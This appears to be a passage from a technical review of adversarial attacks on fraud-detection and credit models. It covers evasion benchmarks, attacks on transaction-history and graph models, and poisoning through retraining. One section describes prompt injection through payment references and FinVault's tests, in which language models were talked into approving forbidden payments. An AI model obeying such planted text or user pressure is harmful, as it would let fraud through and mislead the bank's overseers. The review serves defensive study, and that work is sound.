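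MOEVA, an older attack, creates many variants of a record and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model while changing the record little and breaking few rules. It then combines these into new variants and repeats the process. It does not use the model's internal calculations. With 100 new variants in each of 100 rounds, it needs about 10,000 queries for one loan application. That many queries is practical when testing a model in a laboratory, but no applicant could submit them to a live lender.

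Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD first, then ran MOEVA on the records that CAPGD failed to disguise. The table shows the share of eventual defaults that each network still recognised as bad loans.

| Neural network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
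| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The networks were almost equally good before the attack, so ordinary accuracy gave no hint of which one would hold up.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used the combined attack to compare more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, only one of which, Lending Club, is about credit. It also tested attacks that ignored the rules. On the Lending Club data, these had no effect on the five networks in the table, and TabTransformer still recognised 69.5% of bad loans. This does not show that the networks are robust, because *TabularBench* counts an infeasible record as a failed attack, and attacks that ignore the rules rarely produce a feasible record on this dataset.

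Even the figures from rule-abiding attacks may overstate the model's robustness. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the size budget from 0.5 to 1, TabTransformer correctly identified 2.2% of bad loans, but at a budget of 5 it correctly identified 7.1%. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack would be at least as successful with the larger budget. The search at a budget of 5 must therefore have missed some feasible records that the model would have misclassified.

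### One attack under four protocols

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to find out how much a robustness result depends on the treatment of these rules. They used four public datasets:

- The 284,807 anonymised European card payments from the previous section, with 0.17% fraud.
- 590,540 online payments from a competition called IEEE-CIS, with 3.5% fraud.
- 1,296,675 simulated card payments, known as Sparkov, with 0.6% fraud.
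- 1,340,968 Lending Club loans, of which 20% defaulted.

They trained a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble on each dataset. The ensemble averages the scores of the other two models and a logistic regression. The main attack was CAPGD, with ten steps and a budget of 0.1 for each feature. For a numerical feature, 0.1 means a tenth of its standard deviation.

The attack was run under four protocols. The unconstrained protocol does not enforce the rules for a valid record. The filtering protocol runs the same attack, then counts only the records that satisfy the rules. The repair protocol corrects the record after every step. The last protocol adds a mask so that the attack can change only mutable features.

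One step of the attack with repair and mask looks like this:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(Projε(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + m ⊙ Δ⁽ᵗ⁾))

Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the change the attack proposes. The mask m has a 1 for each mutable feature and a 0 for every other feature, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the change entry by entry. If the attack proposes (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1) for the loan amount, the income and a credit-bureau score, the mask (1, 1, 0) removes the change to the score, leaving (−0.1, +0.1, 0). Projε then trims the total change to fit the budget, and Π repairs the record. The repair protocol leaves out the mask.

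On Lending Club, Π overwrites the instalment with the value from the formula. On the two payment datasets with categories, it sets the largest column in each category to 1 and the rest to 0:

Π(z)ⱼ = 1 if zⱼ is the largest entry, and 0 otherwise

As a side effect, this makes the simulated attacker weaker than a real one. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can change (1, 0, 0) to at most (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which repair turns back into (1, 0, 0). The attack can therefore never switch categories, although a real fraudster can easily buy a different kind of product.

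*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) already describes both repair and masking. Zeng and colleagues write that they used unmodified CAPGD for the unconstrained protocol, but CAPGD as published also repairs records, so they presumably ran it with the rules switched off.

The next table gives the results for the neural network. Each cell shows the average number of feasible flips, meaning feasible records whose classification the attack changed, followed by the PR-AUC in brackets.

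| Dataset | PR-AUC without attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Repair | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 3.7 (0.105) | 3.7 (0.306) | 2,071.0 (0.105) | 2,832.3 (0.105) |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0 (0.075) | 0 (0.433) | 93.7 (0.079) | 4.3 (0.412) |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.626) | 17.0 (0.440) | 13.0 (0.501) |
| European cards | 0.683 | 0 (0.598) | 0 (0.598) | not run | not run |

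On roughly 27,000 Lending Club test loans, an attack constrained by the rules from the start succeeds 2,832.3 times. The filtered results show only 3.7 successful attacks with the same budget, so a lender that looked only at those results would wrongly conclude that its model was practically safe.

The filtered PR-AUC is even more misleading. On IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records was feasible, so the filter should have left nothing to score. Yet the reported PR-AUC is 0.433, exactly the value without an attack. The software must have put the original records back, so the figure measures the model's performance without an attack.

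### Why the mask helps on one dataset and hurts on another

Adding the mask cut the number of feasible flips on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3, but raised it on Lending Club from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. The increase seems odd, because the mask leaves an attacker fewer features to change.

On Lending Club, 73.2% of all flips under the repair protocol were feasible, which implies a total of about 2,830. With the mask there were 2,832, all feasible. The mask therefore hardly changed how often the attack fooled the model, but it stopped the attack from producing invalid records, such as one where a borrower has more open credit accounts than accounts in total. Recalculating the instalment doesn't correct that error. The attack needed to change only fields that borrowers control, such as income and loan amount.

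On IEEE-CIS, the repair protocol produced about 198 flips in total, but only 4.3 remained when the mask froze some of the features. The model must therefore rely mostly on the frozen features. Zeng and colleagues call this mask conservative, so a fraudster who could influence more features would presumably cause more than 4.3 flips.

A bank could use this comparison when it chooses features. A model that relies on what the customer types into a form is easier to fool than one that relies on the bank's own records, even if both are equally accurate on ordinary data.

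The 2,832.3 flips include changes in either direction, so they are not a count of bad loans that the model approved. The attack pushes each record towards the wrong answer for its label, whether the loan was good or bad. This is also why the PR-AUC on Lending Club fell to 0.105, below the roughly 0.20 that a random ranking would score. Honest borrowers don't try to look risky, so a real attack would do less damage to the ranking.

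### Which model looks safest?

CAPGD follows the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each feature. XGBoost doesn't provide one, because its score changes in jumps. To compare all three models, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. They ran it only under the unconstrained and filtering protocols.

On IEEE-CIS, the two protocols gave opposite rankings. Under the unconstrained attack, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109), followed by the ensemble (0.063) and XGBoost (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost ranked first (0.548), followed by the ensemble (0.516) and the neural network (0.432). On Lending Club, XGBoost ranked first under the unconstrained attack, but the ensemble narrowly beat it after filtering (0.367 to 0.360). XGBoost ranked first under both protocols on the other two datasets.

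The filtered ranking is probably a poor measure of robustness. On the three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered scores were within 0.003 of its scores without an attack. If the same is true of the other models, the ranking mostly reflects how well each model performs on ordinary data. Counting the classifications that an attack changes can produce a different ranking. On Lending Club, Square Attack changed about 290 classifications by XGBoost and about 2,800 by each of the other models, yet filtering put the ensemble ahead of XGBoost.

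Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. On the European card payments, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, a slower attack that uses only the model's decisions. Testing with Square Attack alone would have made the model appear robust.

A bank would want to know which model is most robust to an attacker who changes only mutable features and produces only feasible records. FraudBench doesn't provide that comparison for XGBoost, although banks commonly use models of this kind. MOEVA could provide it, since it satisfies both constraints and needs no gradient, but Zeng and colleagues leave it for future work.

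Small samples add to the uncertainty. Each experiment used only three random seeds and a tenth of each dataset, with a fifth of that tenth set aside for testing. This leaves about ten frauds in the European card payment test set, so one missed fraud changes recall by about ten percentage points. That dataset's features are also anonymised and have no known rules to filter by, so the unconstrained and filtered results must be identical.

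### Applicants who alter their own details

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used about 396,000 Lending Club loans to test how much a borrower could gain by lying on an application form. Their attacks could change only the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, credit-card balance, share of the credit limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. Unlike the FraudBench attack, the gradient attacks pushed applications only towards approval, as a real applicant would.

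Before the attack, the three models had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90. The gradient attacks lowered it to between 0.86 and 0.88. In a preliminary test where every feature could be altered, attacks with the same budget lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.78, so most of that drop came from altering features that applicants can't change. The logistic regression model predicted 15,947 defaults under attack instead of 17,232, a fall of 7%.

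The experiment gives applicants too much freedom in some ways. A lender can check a credit-card balance with a credit bureau, and the fields have to be consistent. Suppose Ana earns €5,000 a month and pays €1,000 a month on her debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 20%. If she claims to earn €6,000, the ratio has to fall to 16.7%, but the attack could change her income or the ratio without changing the other.

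The score before the attack is also suspiciously high. On Lending Club data, the networks in TabularBench reached 0.71 to 0.72, and XGBoost reached 0.723. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many ready-made versions of these data contain information that reveals the outcome, and the large gap between the scores suggests a similar problem here. If so, the attack may look weaker than it is, because the model could rely on leaked information that the applicant cannot change.

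Some successful changes are arguably not attacks. A borrower who asks for €9,000 instead of €10,000 has not lied and may really be more likely to repay. Yet a benchmark that lets the loan amount vary keeps the original label, so a loan that defaulted at €10,000 still counts as a default at €9,000.

### Do attacks do more damage in a crisis?

Two studies from December 2025 try to express an attack's damage in money. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a neural network that predicts credit defaults. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and the portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%.

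The 5% increase is in the loss calculated from the model's predictions, not in what the lender would actually lose. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the loan the lender would lose and by the amount outstanding. The probability comes from the model under attack, so a higher expected loss means that the model predicted more defaults. A fraudster wants it to predict fewer. If risky applicants managed to look safe, expected loss would fall while real losses rose. Baviskar also limited each feature separately and didn't enforce rules between features.

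The second study, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), compares calm and stressed periods. It divides Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market, and trains a separate model on each group. Under the same attack, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.0446 for the calm model and by 0.0877 for the stressed one. Baviskar concludes that stress nearly doubles a model's vulnerability.

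I don't think the experiment supports this. Both models had a ROC area of 1.000 before the attack, meaning they ranked every borrower who defaulted above every borrower who repaid. Nobody can predict repayment that well, so the data almost certainly revealed the outcome. Other measures show the opposite, with the attack hurting the calm model more. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for the calm model and 38 for the stressed one, and expected loss rose by 212% and 198%. The stressed model also learned from far fewer loans, which could itself make it more fragile. The United States was not in recession in either year, so the study provides little evidence about a real crisis.

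### Budgets in money

A size budget permits any numerically small change, however hard it would be for the attacker to make. FraudBench's budget of 0.1 allows a change of about $6,000 in annual income, judging by the spread of incomes in the data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used. An applicant can overstate their income by $6,000 just by typing a higher number, but if the lender asks for a payslip, they must also forge a document.

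*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes measuring the attacker's budget in money instead. A cost budget allows any feasible change from x to x′ whose cost c(x, x′) is at most ε, however large the change is. It can also cover categorical features, since switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price but no obvious numerical size. It can make a change in one direction more expensive than the reverse.

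A cost budget still gives every success the same value, although a fraudster earns more from a payment of $2,000 than from one of $200. Kireev and colleagues therefore also define the attacker's profit, which they call utility, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if it reaches some minimum τ:

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here g(x′) is what the attacker gains if the altered record passes. Suppose a fraudster can disguise a $200 payment for $150 and a $2,000 payment for $600, making profits of $50 and $1,400. A cost budget of $300 allows only the first attack, while a minimum profit of $100 allows only the second. A bank that tested its model with the cost budget would miss the more profitable attack.

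Profit is also a better measure than the number of successful attacks in the experiments on real bank records, because the attacker with a perfect evasion rate didn't always steal the most.

The attacker's costs are hard to estimate. Kireev and colleagues point out that the bank needs only a lower bound, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Their cost function covers only the alteration, and their attacker can query the model freely, but a fraudster attacking a live bank also loses money on failed attempts. If the fraudster in the example loses ten stolen cards worth $20 each before a payment passes, the profit on the $2,000 payment falls from $1,400 to $1,200, and the $200 payment makes a loss of $150. A bank could estimate some of these amounts from the prices of stolen cards and its own records of refused payments. FraudBench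 and TabularBench still use size budgets, and Zeng and colleagues name budgets based on money and profit as a next step.

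## Do models that read payment histories or account networks resist better?

Most of the detectors described so far reduce a customer's past to a few totals and averages. Sequence models keep more detail by reading the customer's payments in order, and graph neural networks also use information about which accounts the customer deals with. Both ought to be harder to evade, because a fraudster who chooses today's amount can't change last year's payments or other people's accounts. But a fraudster can add payments to a history, and a gang may control dozens of accounts.

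### How a sequence model reads a history

Suppose Ana's account makes payments of €1, €49 and €900 in one day. The count is 3 and the sum is €950, whatever the order. The order can still be informative, because a thief may try a stolen card with €1 before risking €900. A recurrent network, the older kind of sequence model, can learn this. It keeps a list of numbers, h, that summarises the history, and updates the list after each payment x:

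hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The network computes its score from the final list.

Newer sequence models are mostly transformers, which compare the events in a history with each other. Visa's model, described in *TREASURE* (2025), reads up to 512 payments, which covers more than two years for most cardholders. Revolut's model reads up to 6,500 events and a profile with details such as the date of the customer's first top-up. Ostroukhov and colleagues found that adding the profile to the smallest version raised fraud recall by 85.6% relative to using events alone. A thief can't backdate a first top-up, but can get an early date by taking over an old account.

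Revolut also tested the effect of delayed data by leaving out the latest events, which lowered fraud precision and recall by at most 0.2%. This suggests the model tolerates missing events, but it doesn't show how well the model resists events an attacker adds to mislead it.

### What a few extra payments can do

An early study, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), tested attacks on models that read customers' transaction histories, using data from three large financial institutions. Two of the models predicted the customer's age group, one predicted whether the customer would leave the bank, and one predicted default on a loan, so none was built to detect fraud.

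The attacker had a surrogate model, trained on different customers' data, and could only add payments to the end of a history. One method drew candidate payments from a model of ordinary purchases and kept those that most reduced the surrogate's confidence. Another used the surrogate's gradient to find the most misleading types of merchant. The table shows results for recurrent networks.

| What the model predicts | Accuracy before the attack | Payments added | Predictions changed |
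|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 56% | 2 | 51–55% |
| Age group, second dataset | 66% | 2 | 75–88% |
| Whether the customer leaves | 67% | 2 | 38–45% |
| Loan default | 86% | 6 | 27–56% |

Fursov and colleagues write that about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time, but two added payments did so only on the second age dataset. Even there, the attack that changed 88% of predictions lowered the model's average confidence by only 9 percentage points. Many customers must have been close to the border between two age groups, where a small shift in confidence changes the prediction. The figures also count changes in either direction, so an attack that makes a safe borrower look risky counts as a success.

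The added payments can be small. In a separate test on the first age dataset, one added payment changed 91% of predictions when its amount was capped at 300, and 96% when the cap was 100,000. The small difference suggests that the model relied mainly on the type of merchant. Both rates are much higher than those in the table, perhaps because the attack had access to the target model itself.

Some of the altered histories would look strange to an analyst. On the first age dataset, only 11% of the payments chosen by gradient were of a type the customer had already made, compared with 58% of those drawn from the model of ordinary purchases.

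### Does reading payments in order help?

In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) directly compare a sequence model with one that uses aggregated features. They ran a contest on real bank histories, again with loan default as the target. Competitors could change up to ten of a customer's 300 payments, including old ones, which gave them more freedom than a real applicant has. Afterwards the organisers tested the best entries against each other.

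The next table gives the area under the ROC curve for a recurrent network and for gradient-boosted trees with about 400 aggregated features. A random ranking scores 0.5, and a model that scores lower tends to rank good borrowers as riskier than bad ones.

| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack designed on the network | Attack designed on the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
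| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |

Neither design resisted an attacker who could test changes on the model itself, but both held up well against an attack designed on the other. Reading individual payments therefore gave the sequence model no visible protection. The model may not have used the order of payments much, since Zaytsev and colleagues found that ignoring it did not make predictions worse. Order may well matter more in fraud, where a burst of payments can happen within minutes.

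Keeping a model secret made a much larger difference than the choice of model. With full access to the organisers' network, the best competitors took roughly two weeks to lower its score from 0.69 to about 0.25. When they had to attack each other's unknown models, scores fell by about 0.05 on average.

These networks are far smaller than the models at Visa and Revolut. A longer history gives an attacker more past payments to outweigh, but a larger model may pick up more patterns that an attacker can imitate. The contest results can't show which effect is stronger.

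### How a new link changes a neighbour's score

A graph neural network treats accounts as points and payments as links between them. The model starts with each account's own features, then adds information from the accounts it is linked to. This helps find money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money, because a single transfer through a mule's account often looks ordinary.

A simple version gives every account *i* a starting score *p* from its own behaviour and averages that with the scores of its neighbours:

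sᵢ = ½ pᵢ + ½ · (average of pⱼ over the accounts j linked to i)

Suppose Dina's account sends money to Carl's, which passes it on to Emil's. Ana and Ben are honest customers who pay each other. The bank flags any account that scores above 0.60. Carl then sends Ana a small payment.

| Account | Starting score | Linked to at first | Score before | Score after Carl pays Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | Ben | 0.150 | 0.225 |
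| Ben | 0.20 | Ana | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Carl | 0.50 | Dina, Emil | 0.675 | 0.550 |
| Dina | 0.90 | Carl | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Emil | 0.80 | Carl | 0.650 | 0.650 |

Before the payment, Carl's neighbours average 0.85, so he scores 0.25 + 0.425 = 0.675. Paying Ana makes her one of his neighbours, which lowers the average to 0.60 and his score to 0.55, below the bank's threshold. Ana's own score rises by 50%, although she only received money. A second round of averaging would pass some of that increase on to Ben.

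Real networks exchange long lists of numbers instead of single scores, and they learn how much weight to give each neighbour. These weights strongly affect the result. If the bank weighted links by amount, and Carl had received €5,000 from Dina, sent €4,800 to Emil and paid Ana €10, his score would stay at about 0.68.

### How much do networks add before anyone attacks them?

*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) measured the benefit of network information using five years of Indian retail banking data released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. Investigators had confirmed 2.6% of the accounts as mules. The graph model could connect accounts through shared counterparties, addresses and postcodes. The tree models received 58 features summarising each account and its past activity, but no information about its neighbours.

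On 14,110 test accounts, 373 of them mules, the graph model found 337 mules with 68 false alarms. LightGBM, which the study counts as the best tree model, found 222 with 58 false alarms. Each model had its own threshold, so comparing equal numbers of alerts is fairer. In the first 100 alerts, XGBoost found 99 mules and the graph model 92, so a team that could review only 100 would gain nothing from the network. A team that could review 500 would find about a fifth more mules with the graph model, which found 340 compared with 282 for the best tree model.

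The labels come from the bank's own investigations, so accounts in an undiscovered ring are labelled normal in both training and evaluation. Ahmad and Deodhar didn't test what happens when mules try to evade the model.

### Fraud gangs that add to the network

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) tested such an attack, though not on bank accounts. Its only financial dataset consists of 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed insurer, with links defined by experts. The other datasets contain news articles and online reviews.

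The gang in their experiments already has a group of fraudulent claims, articles or reviews in the system, and wants the detector to accept them. It can't change anything already there, but it can add new items, choose their features, and link them to its own items, to nearby honest ones or to each other. The number it can add depends on how many items are in its group or directly linked to it. With 25 such claims, an insurance gang could normally add five.

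An attack program chooses all the new items and links at once. It trains against a surrogate, an ordinary graph network called GCN. The table shows the share of the gang's original frauds that three specialised fraud detectors classified as genuine before and after the attack.

| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
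| Insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

The attack damaged CARE-GNN and PC-GNN far less on the insurance data than on any other dataset, even though gangs there could add four times as many items for their size. The 94% figure comes from the review data, so a bank that quoted it for financial fraud would badly overstate the study's findings.

Resistance varied widely with the type of graph network. When the attacker's surrogate model was of the same type as the target, the share of insurance frauds missed rose from 28% to 99% for GCN, but only from 16% to 21% for PC-GNN. Fraud detectors like PC-GNN are designed for criminals who surround themselves with honest neighbours, and some learn which neighbours to ignore.

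Larger groups evaded detection better, at least on the news data. The share that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48% to 59% for groups with at most 10 articles and direct neighbours, and from 55% to 99% for groups with more than 1,000. Large groups were also allowed more additions, so the difference isn't purely an effect of size.

The test favours the attacker in three ways. The gang can see the whole network, whereas a criminal with ten bank accounts sees only the payments in and out of those ten. The gang can also give a new claim almost any features, including a treatment that doesn't match the diagnosis. Finally, the results count only the original frauds, even though an investigator could follow the links from any added claims the detector flagged back to the rest of the gang.

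### Launderers who reroute their own transfers

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to banking in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. They attacked a graph network that classifies individual transfers in IBM's synthetic bank data as laundering or legitimate. The launderer could redirect illicit transfers, but only to accounts already involved in laundering. The amounts, times and senders of those transfers stayed the same, as did all honest customers' payments.

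This attacker did limited damage even with complete knowledge of the model and the network. Rerouting up to 5% of the illicit transfers lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%. Rerouting up to half of them lowered it by up to a fifth, much more than choosing new recipients at random did. Heijmans and colleagues eliminated most of that extra loss by training the model on rerouted transfers.

Models seem to resist better when launderers can change only their own transfers. In a separate experiment on artificial networks, the attacker could redirect anyone's payments. Redirecting 10% of them reduced the average PR-AUC for 11 patterns from 99% to 80%. The model became especially poor at finding loops of five or six accounts, probably because redirecting a single payment can break a loop.

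The attack on the IBM data still permits some impossible payments. Suppose a mule's account receives €5,000 and sends on €4,800. If the launderer redirects the €5,000 to another mule, the €4,800 payment stays in the data, although the first account may no longer have the money. Having to keep every account funded would limit a launderer's options, but real launderers can split a transfer, wait a week or recruit another mule, which the experiment didn't allow. The one-fifth loss could therefore be larger or smaller at a real bank.

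### Are histories and networks really harder to fake?

Building a convincing payment history takes time, but a gang can instead recruit people who already have one. In the Indian data, the median mule account had 1,196 transactions before the models scored it, compared with 1,987 for other accounts. Ahmad and Deodhar also mention an Indian registry that has circulated more than two million suspected mule accounts to banks. Organised criminals seem to have little difficulty obtaining either long histories or a supply of accounts.

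They can't easily make the account behave as it did before. Once a student's account starts receiving large sums and being emptied the same day, the change stands out against its genuine history. The graph model found 337 mules, which shows that such traces were detectable, though these people had presumably not tried to deceive that particular model.

Extra accounts can also hurt a gang. In the five-account example, Carl's links to Dina and Emil raised his score from 0.50 to 0.675. Each mule account that the bank identifies makes the accounts linked to it look more suspicious, so the gang needs links to accounts that look clean, and those stop looking clean if it uses them heavily. Sending small payments to honest strangers is cheaper. A bank can make this less effective by giving little weight to small outgoing payments, since customers don't choose who sends them money.

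The evidence of resistance is therefore stronger for models that read account networks than for those that read payment histories. Account networks add information that a single fraudster mostly can't control, and the fraud-specific detectors lost little performance under attack on the insurance data. With sequence models, a few payments changed many predictions, and the one direct comparison with aggregated features showed no advantage. None of the experiments described here tested attacks on either design using a real bank's fraud or laundering data.

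### Can text in a payment mislead a language model?

Some banks may soon use language models to help review alerts. These models would read text that a criminal can write, such as a payment reference or an uploaded invoice. An instruction hidden in that text might cause the model to close the case, which researchers call prompt injection. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which proposes using language models to sort money-laundering alerts, identifies untrusted documents as a possible route for this attack.

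*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It gave ten language models tools and a working database in 31 simulated financial jobs, including reviews of cross-border transfers and suspicious transactions. An attack counted as successful only if the model did something forbidden, such as approving a payment that broke the rules. Success rates ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. The attackers tried eight techniques on each of 107 weaknesses, and at least one technique worked on 21% to 86% of the weaknesses, depending on the model.

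These attacks were requests from the user, who might claim to be a senior manager or describe the payment as a test. A language model is meant to follow its user's instructions, within limits, but not instructions in a payment reference, so the rates can't be applied to planted text. Yang and colleagues also report rates by type of work, but their appendix lists the analysis of suspicious transactions under credit and the review of cross-border transfers under securities. Their money-laundering figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how well money-laundering reviews withstand attack.

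## Can fraudsters change what a model learns?

In the attacks described so far, the fraudster looks for inputs that a fixed model misclassifies. But banks retrain their models as customers' habits and criminals' methods change, and undetected frauds enter the new training data labelled as genuine payments. A successful evasion attack can therefore become a poisoning attack.

### How a missed fraud becomes training data

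Suppose a bank retrains its model every two weeks. On 1 March a thief sends €290 from Ana's account, and the model accepts the payment. Ana reads her statement on 31 March and reports the theft. By then the bank has retrained the model twice, on 14 and 28 March, with the theft labelled as a genuine payment each time. Her report corrects the label only for later retrainings.

The bank could wait 30 days before it treats an unreported payment as genuine. The €290 would then never enter the training data under the wrong label. But the model would always be a month behind, so in mid-December its training data would include almost none of this year's Christmas shopping. Adding confirmed frauds straight away would help only partly, because if the newest training examples are all frauds, the model may learn to associate anything typical of December with fraud.

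### How small steps move a customer's profile

Suppose the bank flags any payment above three times the average of Ana's last ten payments, and updates that average every two weeks. Her last ten payments were €100 each, so the limit is €300 and a theft of €900 would fail. Between updates, Ana makes three more payments of €100, and the thief makes two just under the limit.

| Round | Limit | Each of the thief's two payments | Average after the round |
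|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300 | €290 | €138 |
| 2 | €414 | €400 | €198 |
| 3 | €594 | €580 | €256 |
| 4 | €768 | €750 | €326 |

The limit is now €978, so a payment of €900 passes. The thief has already taken €4,040.

The bank's rule stayed the same, and only Ana's average changed. A bank that stopped retraining but kept updating its aggregated features would be just as exposed to this attack. Retraining adds a second danger, because a model trained on enough mislabelled frauds may let more suspicious transactions through for every customer.

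Learning only from payments that raised no alert doesn't prevent this, since none of the thief's payments raised one. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies the same situation outside finance. There, the restriction forces the attacker to work gradually but doesn't prevent the attack.

A bank could cap how fast the average rises, say at 10% per round. After four rounds the limit would be €439 instead of €978. But if Ana moves to a flat that costs €900 a month, the bank would keep flagging her rent for about 24 weeks unless it made an exception for payments she confirms.

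It could also compare each payment with an older profile. Using Ana's average from two months ago would still catch the €900 theft, but it would also flag her new rent. Keeping an older model without the older profile wouldn't help here, because the old rule gives the same answer when applied to the new average.

### A simulated attack on an Italian bank's records

Paladini, Monti, Carminati and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attack on bank transfers in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. The set-up follows the earlier evasion experiments. The attacker's surrogate again learned from 2012–13 records and the bank's detectors from 2014–15 records. Most of the frauds were synthetic.

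The attacker controlled 30 accounts for eight weeks. They studied each victim's spending, tested planned payments on the surrogate, and lowered the amount whenever the surrogate flagged one. If the bank's detector flagged a payment, the bank locked the account. Otherwise the payment entered the customer's history and the training data as genuine, and the attacker tried larger amounts after the next retraining. Three versions of the attacker raised the amounts at different speeds.

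The researchers tested a random forest, XGBoost, a neural network, logistic regression, an active-learning system and a support vector machine, which draws a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A black-box attacker stole between €41,995 and €349,876, and the bank noticed the attack on 54% to 91% of victims. Knowing the bank's features and retraining schedule gave attackers no consistent advantage. A white-box attacker stole up to €1,029,231 without triggering an alert.

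Patience didn't pay, at least within eight weeks. The black-box attacker who raised amounts most slowly stole the least from every detector.

The detectors in the simulation wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of genuine payments, far more than analysts could review. A real bank would have to flag fewer payments, which would make the attack easier. But the simulated customers never reported a theft, and reports from real customers would make the attack harder. The largest black-box total comes to about €11,700 per victim, and many people would notice that much missing from their account within two months.

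### Did the attack change the model or only the profiles?

The reported poisoning rates correspond to only 55 to 113 accepted frauds among about 476,000 transactions, so poisoning may not explain why the amount stolen by the black-box attacker grew by 21% to 128% a week on average.

The training gave recent payments more weight, using the formula w = e^(−t/k), where t is a payment's age and k is half a year. A new payment therefore counted about 1.65 times as much as one from three months earlier. Even so, a hundred payments probably couldn't do much to a model that learns from the whole bank's traffic. They could easily change the averages of 30 customers, as in Ana's case, and the attacker was also deliberately raising the amounts.

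Paladini and colleagues compared weekly retraining with retraining every two weeks but didn't test a bank that left its model unchanged, so their results can't separate these effects. In most tests, the retraining interval made no substantial difference. The exception was the white-box attack on the neural network, in which the attacker stole almost twice as much when the bank retrained weekly.

Lunghi and colleagues may therefore be right that a few criminals can hardly poison a bank's whole model, but criminals need far fewer payments to shift the profiles of accounts they have taken over.

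### Training on invented frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that adapts adversarial training to this problem. Before each retraining, the bank copies some genuine payments and changes the details a thief can't easily imitate, such as the payee's account and the internet connection, but keeps the amount and time. If the current model accepts an altered copy, the bank labels it "fraud" and uses it to replace the original in the training data.

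The table shows the average amount stolen across the attacker's three speeds, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, with defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
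| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |

The defence worked mainly by catching the thief's first attempt. Once a fraud had got through, the bank was less successful at stopping later ones. With the support vector machine and the fastest black-box attacker, the total stolen fell by 91%, but its weekly growth rose from 105% to 204%. The method also needs clean training data to start from, so it can't repair a model that fraudsters have already poisoned.

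False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. For the bank in the earlier example, with its million payments, even the smallest increase would mean at least 5,800 more false alarms. Customers whose circumstances change are the most likely to suffer. If Ana travels abroad and pays a new landlord over the hotel's internet connection, her payment looks much like one of the invented frauds.

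Screening the data for outliers had no consistent effect. With two screening methods, the average black-box theft changed by between −19% and +46%, depending on the detector. Paladini and colleagues attribute these swings to the random choice of victims. The attacker had designed the payments to resemble ordinary spending, so an outlier test had little to detect. With swings this large, the 6% reduction for the active-learning system may also be due to chance.

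### Later attacks from the same group

Two master's theses at the same university, Politecnico di Milano, extended the attack. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2021–22) attacked 15 customers and compared making larger payments with making more frequent ones. In the cautious grey-box attack with weekly retraining, larger payments to Italian accounts brought in €0.96–2.01 million, depending on the detector, and more frequent payments brought in €0.85–1.25 million. Attacks through foreign transfers, which the detectors treated as more suspicious, brought in less than €60,000 in all of these tests.

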